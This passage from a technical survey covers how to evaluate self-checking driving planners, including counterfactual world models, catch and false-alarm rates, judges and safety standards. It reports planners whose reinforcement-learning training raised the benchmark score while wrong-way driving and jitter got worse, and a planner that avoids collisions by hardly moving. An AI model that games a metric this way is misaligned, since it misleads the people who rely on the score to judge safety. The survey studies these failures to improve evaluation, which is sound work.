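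The researchers tested two openly released world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, first with the history alone and then with evidence from the rest of the recording.

| Event | Vista, history only | Vista, with the recording | DrivingWorld, history only | DrivingWorld, with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
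| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All 186 cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Given only the history, both models produced videos that were closer overall to the event-free run than to what actually happened. The low scores don't prove that the models forecast badly, since even a perfect forecaster couldn't know that a hidden car was about to emerge. The simulator's unfamiliar images may also have lowered the scores, because both models learned from real video.

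To supply the missing evidence, the researchers estimate how far away each pixel in the recording is and turn the pixels into points in space. They then work out how those points would look from the camera's new position, and the world model fills in whatever the recording doesn't show. Moving the pixels accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since the scores were already 0.68 and 0.67 before the world model filled the gaps and the researchers blended the result. The experiment confirms that the recording contains the missing information, but it doesn't show that the world models can reason about counterfactuals once they have it.

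The recovered fraction is also a blunt measure. When the researchers supplied a frame from a different case with a similar event, Vista still scored 0.62 and DrivingWorld 0.64, although a separate measure of image quality showed that the pictures were badly wrong. With evidence from half a second too early, they scored only 0.40 and 0.41. The score therefore depends more on whether a similar vehicle appears at about the right time than on whether the scene is the right one. It also doesn't measure whether the cars would have collided.

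#### One second, and nobody reacts

The benchmark covers the first second after the action changes, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about eight metres. At the crossing in the earlier example, mild braking took more than five seconds to stop the car, so a one-second video would end long before the outcome was clear.

As in NAVSIM, the other road users don't react to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that drivers take about a second to perceive and react to a change, but the assumption fails over longer periods. They collected only ten cases with pedestrians, too few to report separately.

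### Correcting a prediction with the recorded outcome

A counterfactual world model takes the recorded outcome as an extra input and predicts how a different action would have changed it. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) compares this to editing a picture, and using an ordinary world model to generating a new one.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), released in November, presents a way to build one from an ordinary world model without retraining it:

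estimate = recorded outcome + prediction for the alternative action − prediction for the action taken

Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h brakes mildly, at one metre per second squared, for two seconds. The world model predicts that it will cover 14.7 metres, but it covers 15.7 because the road slopes downhill more steeply than the model accounts for. For firmer braking, at three metres per second squared, the model predicts 10.7 metres. The corrected estimate is 15.7 + 10.7 − 14.7 = 11.7 metres, which is right because the slope adds one metre however hard the car brakes.

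Now suppose the road is level, but ice halves the effect of the brakes. The car again covers 15.7 metres with mild braking, so the corrected estimate for firmer braking is again 11.7 metres. The car would actually cover 13.7 metres, because halving the brakes' effect takes away more deceleration when the car brakes harder. It is impossible to tell from the recorded distance alone which of the two answers is right.

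The paper proves a more general version of this problem. Two worlds can produce identical statistics for every action and still differ in what would have happened in one recorded episode under a different action. More data or a larger model can't resolve the ambiguity, so every method has to add an assumption about how the world works. This method needs several, and driving can violate all of them. The paper's examples of failure include hidden objects and braking on ice.

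| What the method needs | How driving can violate it |
|---|---|
| The hidden disturbance adds its own force and doesn't scale the command | Ice weakens the brakes |
| Nothing makes contact during the interval | The car hits something |
| The interval is short | The question covers several seconds |
| The model's input determines how the action will play out | A car is hidden in a side street |
| The recorded action depended only on what the model can see, apart from random variation | The driver braked because of something in the mirror |
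| The training data covers the alternative action | The question is about an emergency swerve |

The second row is a particular problem for safety work because the method may estimate how close two cars would have come, but it becomes unreliable at the moment of contact.

The correction works well when its assumptions hold. In four simulated tasks, including moving a robot hand and carrying liquid, ordinary predictions explained 38 to 46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes. With the correction, the same models explained 86 to 96%. Even a predictor given the exact simulator, but not the recorded outcome, explained only about 50%. When a fault scaled the robot hand's commands, much as ice reduces braking, the correction made predictions worse, and they explained at most 11% of the variation, compared with 41 to 42% without it. None of the tests involved road driving.

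### Where the difference matters

#### Incident review

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that, in the company's model of human drivers, a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is a strict counterfactual because it keeps the child, the SUV and the timing fixed and changes only the driver's reaction.

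In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that a careful human would have slowed down earlier, amid the chaos of school drop-off, or taken a different route. Both claims could be true, because they change the action at different moments. If the car had already slowed to 15 mph at the spot where it was when the child appeared, the same braking would have stopped it in time. The same braking over the same distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed, here at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225.

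But a car that slowed down earlier would have reached the SUV later, and the child might already have crossed or seen the car coming. A reviewer who imagines an earlier change can therefore assume that less of the recording would have stayed the same.

#### Training labels

Developers may use a world model to label what would have happened in a recorded scene if the vehicle had acted differently. In the side-street case, a direct prediction would usually label acceleration as safe, even though the recording shows the car that the vehicle would have hit. Across many scenes, an accurate model would still estimate the overall risk correctly, but many of its individual labels would contradict the recordings.

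Independent predictions also mix the effect of an action with luck. If a pedestrian steps out in the imagined future for braking but not in the one for accelerating, accelerating may look better. Kim and colleagues avoid this by comparing actions under the same chance events. They tested this on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles. Players trained with an ordinary world model hit 7.9% of obstacles on average, and those trained with a counterfactual one hit 3.8%. Results with the ordinary model varied widely between the 15 training runs, so the more reliable benefit may be that fewer runs fail badly.

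A developer can avoid abduction by starting from a drive that the world model generated itself. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes storing the random numbers used to generate such a drive and reusing them with a different action. For a recorded drive, the model has to infer those numbers, and can do so only approximately. Reusing the exact numbers shows what would have happened in the model's own world, which may differ from what would have happened on a real street.

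#### Judging a rejected plan

Suppose a self-check rejects "accelerate" at the side street and the car brakes instead. An evaluator who uses a direct prediction to judge whether the rejection was necessary will probably see an empty junction and record a false alarm, even though the check prevented a crash.

A strict counterfactual can also mislead an evaluator who uses it to judge the decision, because it shows only what rejecting the plan prevented in one drive. Whether the rejection was reasonable depends on the crash risk at the time, which is a question about intervention. With the invented 5% risk, accelerating would cause a crash in only five of 100 such drives, but rejecting that plan is right in all 100 because a 5% chance of a crash is far too high.

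#### Live checks

A check in a moving car can't use F+, because those events haven't happened yet. Direct prediction is the right method here, provided that its risk estimates are accurate. A live check that gives accelerating a 5% risk hasn't made an error just because a car then emerges.

The recent past can still help if the cause of the last surprise is still present. *Counterfactual World Models* gave simulated systems a fault that lasted for three steps and used the error from earlier steps to correct later plans. Success rates rose from 4–25% to 11–51%, depending on the task and image network. When the disturbance changed at random at every step, success changed by between −4 and 6 percentage points, and with no disturbance it fell by 4 to 15 points. A driving model could use the same correction on a long downhill slope, but it couldn't use what happened at one side street to predict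 whether a car will emerge from the next.

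## How to measure whether unsafe plans are caught

To measure how often a self-check catches unsafe plans, an evaluator has to know which first plans were unsafe and what happened to each one. Most published results instead average over all plans, safe and unsafe. An average can show that a system improved, but not whether the self-check was responsible.

### Why the usual scores aren't enough

Rare events barely change the average trajectory error. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, and a perfect check moves each unsafe plan three metres closer to the human driver's path. The average error over all plans then falls by three millimetres, which the variation between two training runs could easily hide.

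An overall collision rate counts only the dangerous plans that remain after self-checking. It combines the effects of better first plans, unsafe plans caught, unsafe plans missed and harmful corrections in one number. A planner can also keep its collision rate low by hardly moving. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the planner LAW in dangerous scenarios and in matching control scenarios. Before extra training, LAW had no incidents in the control scenarios, but its progress score there was only 0.041, and it didn't get through any of the dangerous scenarios safely.

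Measures of video realism typically compare the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so a video in which a van fades away just before impact can score well if the rest of it looks like ordinary traffic. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* concludes that such measures don't reveal when a world model has replaced a crash with a harmless ending.

### The table an evaluation needs

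For each scene, the evaluator should record whether the first plan was safe, whether the check flagged it, and whether the final plan was safe. Here is an example with invented figures for 10,000 plans, of which 200 were unsafe at first:

| First plan | Verdict of the check | Final plan safe | Final plan unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Flagged | 120 | 20 |
| Unsafe | Passed | 0 | 60 |
| Safe | Flagged | 450 | 30 |
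| Safe | Passed | 9,320 | 0 |

The three rates follow from the table:

- catch rate = unsafe first plans that end up safe ÷ all unsafe first plans = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%
- false alarm rate = safe first plans that the check flags ÷ all safe first plans = 480 ÷ 9,800 = 4.9%
- harmful correction rate = safe first plans that end up unsafe ÷ all safe first plans = 30 ÷ 9,800 = 0.3%

If flagging a plan transfers control to a fallback system that can reliably stop the car, the 20 failed repairs also count as catches, and the catch rate is 70%.

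This check reduces the number of unsafe plans from 200 to 110, or from 2.0% to 1.1% of all plans. A different check could get the same result by repairing 90 unsafe plans and harming no safe ones, but its catch rate would be only 45%. The two checks need different improvements, because the first makes some safe plans unsafe and the second misses more than half of the unsafe ones.

The zeros in the table are correct only if the car follows a plan unchanged once it passes the check. This isn't guaranteed in a model like CF-VLA, whose first plan contains only meta-actions. To get a trajectory for that first plan, the evaluator can make the model write "Action:" straight after it, which skips the check.

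Sorting outcomes into safe and unsafe also hides how bad they are. A revision that reduces an impact from 40 to 10 km/h still counts as a miss, and hard braking for an imaginary pedestrian counts as harmless if nobody is following. The evaluator should also record impact speed, the smallest gap to other road users and the hardest braking.

### A protocol for filling in the table

1. Define an unsafe plan before seeing any results, and choose a judge that played no part in training the model.
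2. Collect unsafe plans that the model produced itself, and add planted ones as a separate group.
3. Run the first plan and the final plan from the same moment in the same simulated world.
4. Compare the outcome the model imagined for its first plan with the simulated outcome of that plan.
5. Repeat the test with the check disabled, with the check forced on every plan, and with a random second draft in place of the check.
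6. Report results separately for plans about which the model was confident.

A model's own unsafe plans are slow to collect. To find more of them, Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on 117 hazardous or unusual scenes. They found 19 cases in which an unsafe trajectory accompanied sound reasoning, and 15 remained after review by a second annotator. Planted errors are much easier to produce, but they can overstate the catch rate. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses them to compare six configurations of a simulated highway driver, with 108 faulty runs for each. It records false rejections as well as detections, as a test of a self-check should. Its faults are bad route commands, such as ones that make a required checkpoint unreachable, so its detection rate doesn't measure how often plans that would cause a collision are caught.

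Hazardous scenes are a good source of unsafe plans, but the false alarm rate has to be measured in ordinary traffic, because the check will mostly run there.

The fourth step identifies lucky catches. Suppose a model misses a pedestrian but brakes because it predicts a red light that isn't there. The table counts this as a catch, although the car would have hit the pedestrian without that error. Recording what the model predicted the car would hit, and when, separates these cases from those where it predicted the actual collision.

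Evaluators can find where unsafe plans get through by disabling the check and by forcing it to run. If the model catches 60% of unsafe plans when it chooses whether to check, and 75% when it must check every plan, skipped checks account for 15 percentage points of the misses. The other 25% get through even when the check runs. Peng and colleagues made this comparison for CF-VLA but published trajectory errors rather than catch rates. Chen and colleagues compared versions of IRR-Drive that always or never check, but trained each version separately. The versions' first plans may therefore differ too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of running the check during driving.

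The random second draft controls for luck. Many planners produce a different plan each time they run. If such a planner makes an unsafe plan 40% of the time in a difficult scene, running it again replaces an unsafe plan with a safe one 60% of the time. A self-check with a catch rate of 60% in that scene would be no better than a random second draft.

Confident mistakes should have their own row because a check is most likely to repeat them. In the invented table, the model might have been confident in 80 of its 200 unsafe plans. If the check caught 8 of those and 112 of the other 120, the overall catch rate would still be 60%, but it would be 10% for the confident mistakes and 93% for the rest.

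### Running several plans from the same moment

A simulator can run different plans from the same starting point, as in the matched replays used to test counterfactual predictions. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) produces 13 futures for each scene this way. An expert program with access to the simulator's internal data first drives a complete route in CARLA. The researchers find the moment just before the expert responds to a hazard, then replay the route 12 times. In each replay, the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right at one of three strengths for 2.5 seconds before the expert takes over again.

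Because each replay starts from the beginning of the route, the other cars may not be in exactly the same places when the manoeuvre begins. The researchers measured these differences and discarded scenes where they were too large. They also discarded scenes with missing runs or where the car hadn't received the intended commands, which was the most common problem. Only 606 of 2,467 scenes passed every test. Anyone who runs first and final plans side by side should expect to lose scenes in the same way.

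Khanzada and colleagues then trained models to predict what would happen under each manoeuvre. On 87 test scenes, a model given the car's recent history and the proposed manoeuvre predicted the car's path with an average error of 2.2 metres. The error was 4.2 metres with the history alone and 4.9 metres with the manoeuvre alone, so a useful prediction needs both inputs.

They also used the predictions to choose among the 13 plans. Each plan's score combines the smallest gap to other road users, progress and comfort. The simulator had already run every plan, so they could look up the true score of each choice.

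| How the plan was chosen | Average score | Best of the 13 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.467 | 8% |
| Always the expert's plan | 0.536 | 13% |
| By predicted outcome | 0.570 | 39% |
| Best possible | 0.611 | 100% |

Choosing by predicted outcome closed about 46% of the difference between the expert's plan and the best possible choice. But it reduced the average smallest gap to other road users by 3.3 centimetres, and the researchers had decided in advance that this gap mustn't shrink. The reduction may be too small to matter, but it shows that a combined score can rise while one of its safety terms gets worse.

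The model also predicted futures that were too similar, with a spread typically about 65% of the real one. A check with this fault will tend to underestimate the difference between a dangerous plan and a safe alternative.

BranchDrive doesn't provide a catch rate, because Khanzada and colleagues haven't validated its collision labels and make no claim about classifying plans as safe or unsafe. Its design would suit the task if the evaluator replaced the fixed manoeuvres with a model's first and final plans. The tested model should also keep driving after the 2.5-second mark, when BranchDrive's expert takes over, because the expert may rescue the car from a position the tested model couldn't handle.

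### Traffic and controls that respond

Replayed traffic, as in NAVSIM, is particularly a problem when testing corrections, because a correction changes how the ego vehicle moves and replayed cars don't react as real drivers would. Suppose the first plan is to pull out in front of an approaching car. A real driver might slow down, but the replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the ego vehicle, so the evaluator records an unsafe plan. If the correction is to stop suddenly, a replayed car behind may hit the ego vehicle even though a real driver would have stopped. Replayed traffic can distort both the catch rate and the harmful correction rate.

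*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a planner in a learned simulation where other road users respond. The planner works from tracked positions instead of camera images and writes no text. It proposes its movement for the next half second, and a separately trained critic predicts whether this will lead to a collision within a short period, such as 2.5 seconds. If so, the planner proposes another movement, taking into account those the critic has already rejected.

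In closed-loop tests on Waymax, a driving simulator, CorrectionPlanner's collision rate was more than 20% lower than that of other learned planners. This result and CriticVLA's on Bench2Drive are among the few closed-loop results for planners that check and correct themselves. However, the Waymax tests compare whole planners, so they can't show how many unsafe proposals CorrectionPlanner's critic caught.

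How simulated traffic behaves can change the size of a result. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared the planner Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. Its closed-loop score rose by 0.034 with replayed traffic and by 0.067 with traffic that reacted. In another simulator, they compared moving the car exactly along the requested path with having a controller steer a simulated car along it. Some gains from training turned into losses when they switched methods, so a test of a self-check should use controls that resemble those of the real car.

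Open-loop training can make closed-loop driving worse. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel*, AutoVLA initially got through 59.5% of the dangerous scenarios safely. After extra open-loop training this fell to 22.7%, and after two rounds of closed-loop training it rose to 78.5%. *DriveMind* (2026) accordingly treats its planner's NAVSIM result as a complement to the closed-loop result on Bench2Drive.

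### Choosing the judge

#### Scores that also train the model

A score is weak evidence of safety if the model has learned to maximize it. For IRR-Drive, Chen and colleagues used the PDMS to select difficult scenes, help write the criticisms, decide when the model may skip a check, reward the model, and test it. Any danger that the PDMS ignores could go unnoticed at all five stages.

One such danger is driving on the wrong side of the road. The PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched on everything the score measures, but one trajectory in each pair travelled against traffic, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average scores differed by 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 100. An evaluator who used the PDMS to decide which plans were unsafe would therefore count a self-check's rejections of the wrong-way plans as false alarms.

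The researchers then examined released planners before and after reinforcement learning. The two DiffusionDrive rows show successive versions of that planner. The first three measures are on the 0-to-100 scale, and jitter is how much the planned heading wobbles, in radians.

| Planner | PDMS | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B, before | 86.3 | 98.0 | 86.0 | 0.50 |
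| ReCogDrive-2B, after | 90.5 | 96.7 | 80.2 | 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive, before | 88.1 | 98.1 | 86.0 | 0.62 |
| DiffusionDrive, after | 90.9 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 1.99 |
| NoRD, before | 73.8 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 0.99 |
| NoRD, after | 84.6 | 96.3 | 82.7 | 0.78 |

ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive scored higher on the PDMS but got worse on all three other measures. Training on a score doesn't always have this effect. NoRD improved on every measure, perhaps because it started from a much lower level. Jitter goes unpunished partly because NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car after a controller has smoothed the plan. Removing more than 70% of the jitter from DiffusionDrive's plans changed the PDMS by less than one point.

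#### Rules, language models and people

Even a rule that played no part in training may penalize reasonable human driving. NAVSIM's second version has an extended score, the EPDMS, which does include driving direction. Human drivers score only 0.90 out of 1 on it in the test scenes. One reason is that the EPDMS penalizes a car for staying more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, which people often do for good reasons, such as leaving room around a stopped vehicle.

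*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different judges agree with a person in such cases. Each pair contained the human driver's path and an alternative that did better or worse on lane keeping or progress, and both paths had full marks on everything else. The paper's main author chose the better path in each of 1,166 test pairs. The researchers compared these choices with those of the EPDMS, several vision-language models and their own judge, also called DriveCritic, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for the task.

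| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without extra training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the task | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

The EPDMS did worse than guessing because Song and colleagues chose pairs on which they expected it to fail, so the 41.4% is not an estimate of how often the EPDMS is wrong in general. Among the general-purpose models, o3 and GPT-5 were only slightly better than guessing, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was slightly worse. All three date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

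DriveCritic's 76% is below the 78% that a judge would have scored by always picking the human driver's path, which the annotator preferred in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. For more than half of the training pairs, the researchers assumed that the human's path was better. DriveCritic may therefore have learned partly to recognize human driving, which would help little in judging two plans from the same model. It also changed its choice in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

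Clear instructions seem to matter a lot. GPT-5 reached 82% on the pairs that differed only in progress when its prompt included rules from the annotator's guidelines. But those guidelines reflect one person's judgement, and the researchers didn't measure whether other people would agree.

People may find it easier to agree on whether a plan is dangerous than on which of two collision-free paths is better, which is what these pairs test. When Yu and colleagues had a second annotator review plans from hazardous scenes, the two annotators agreed on safety in 17 of 18 cases but on whether the trajectory matched the text in only 14. One reasonable approach is to use a simulator to detect collisions, have several people judge the remaining cases from written criteria, and publish their rate of agreement with the results.

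### Why most alarms may be false

A check can have a high catch rate and a low false alarm rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Take a catch rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 8%, the figures for the neutral world model on accident videos and uneventful clips. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and that the rates carry over to ordinary driving. Then 100,000 plans give these results:

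| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Safe plans | 7,992 | 91,908 | 99,900 |

Only 86 of the 8,078 alarms, or about 1%, are real. A car that makes ten plans a second produces 100,000 in less than three hours, so it would average 48 false alarms a minute, far too many for it to brake at each one.

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. Requiring alarms from two separate checks would also help. If both checks had the original rates and their errors were independent, this rule would catch 74 of the 100 unsafe plans and raise 639 false alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be real. The errors are unlikely to be that independent if the checks share a planner's view of the scene.

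Yu and colleagues' results illustrate how much a monitor's false alarm share depends on the test set. Their best monitor flagged seven of nine unsafe plans and 18 of 91 safe ones, so 28% of its alarms were for unsafe plans. Unsafe plans made up 9% of the test because the researchers had selected scenes for variety. If only one plan in 1,000 were unsafe, and the monitor flagged the same proportions of safe and unsafe plans, about 0.4% of its alarms would be for unsafe plans. Two existing safety monitors that ignore the model's text did worse on the same plans. One that looks for unusual camera images flagged three unsafe plans and 16 safe ones, and one that applies a two-second following rule flagged four unsafe plans and 33 safe ones.

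### How many unsafe plans a test needs

A check that catches every unsafe plan in a test may still miss others. Suppose it catches all of 300 independent unsafe plans. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on m of about 1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of plans gives approximately the same limit.

| Unsafe plans tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
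|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, it takes about 300,000 ordinary plans to find 300 unsafe ones. By the same arithmetic, a check would have to pass more than 3,300 safe plans in a row to establish a false alarm rate below 0.09%. The 8% figure is based on only 50 clips.

The calculation also requires plans that are independent, and consecutive plans from one drive are nearly copies of each other. Suppose the 300 unsafe plans come from 30 scenes, with ten plans from each, and the results within a scene have a correlation of 0.9. The number of independent plans they are worth is roughly:

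300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 33

The limit on the miss rate then rises from 1% to about 9%. Khanzada and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating each of their 606 scenes as one unit, although the scenes contain 7,878 trajectories in total. They also keep all 13 trajectories from a scene together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so a model can't score well by memorizing a scene from training.

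The limit applies only to the kinds of danger in the sample. Three hundred catches at pedestrian crossings are weak evidence of how the check handles smoke or a closed freeway lane.

### Whether the stated risk is right

Some checks produce a probability instead of a verdict, and an evaluator can infer one for others. If a world model generates ten videos of the same plan and three end in a collision, the implied collision risk is 30%. The probability that CF-VLA assigns to the word "Thinking:" could be used similarly, although it reflects whether the plan needs revising for any reason, not just because it is dangerous.

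To test calibration, the evaluator groups plans by their stated risk and compares the average in each group with the share that turned out to be unsafe. The figures in this example are invented:

| Stated risk | Plans | Average stated risk | Actually unsafe | Number unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 90,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 270 |
| 1 to 10% | 8,000 | 4% | 5% | 400 |
| 10 to 50% | 1,500 | 25% | 22% | 330 |
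| Above 50% | 500 | 80% | 60% | 300 |

An average over all plans hides the model's confident mistakes. Averaged this way, the stated risk is off by only 0.4 percentage points. But the plans in the first row, where the confident mistakes are, are three times as dangerous as stated, and they include 270 of the 1,300 unsafe plans.

The table also shows how well each alarm threshold would work. An alarm at 10% would catch 630 of the 1,300 unsafe plans, or 48%, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. An alarm at 1% would catch 79%, with a false alarm rate of 9.1%, but would still miss every unsafe plan in the first row.

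Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful check. A model that gave every plan a risk of 1.3%, the average in this example, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish a safe plan from an unsafe one. The evaluator therefore also has to measure the catch and false alarm rates.

Khanzada and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to turn their predictions into a cautious check. In each of 88 scenes, they measured how much the model overestimated the smallest gap to other road users, taking the worst error among 12 alternative manoeuvres. A safety margin of 7.5 metres covered that error in 95% of the scenes. But with this margin, the check rejected every alternative in every scene and always kept the expert's plan, so it could never recommend braking or steering away, even when that was the better choice. A single margin for all situations has to be wide enough for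 the worst predictions, so a practical check would need a margin that shrinks when the model's predictions are reliable.

### What safety standards ask for

The main safety standards for cars don't set a catch rate for a model that judges its own driving plans, but ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, has a relevant requirement. It lets designers split a strict safety requirement between two components only if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. A driving VLA that plans and checks with the same network would have difficulty meeting that condition.

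ISO 26262 also sets a target similar to a catch rate. At its strictest level, single faults that no safety mechanism covers should account for at most 1% of the failure rate of safety-related hardware. This target applies to random failures, such as a damaged memory cell. Engineers can estimate the types and frequencies of these failures in advance, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a driving model can misjudge a pedestrian.

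ISO 21448 is a closer match because it covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but can't handle the situation, and it calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A catch rate could be part of that evidence if the developer also justified the choice of scenes, the judge and the sample size.

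Little published research on planners that learn to drive directly from sensor data meets that standard. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that the public evidence for their safety consists mainly of benchmark results and formal verification is much less developed. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need additional mechanisms that monitor or limit the planner while the car is moving.
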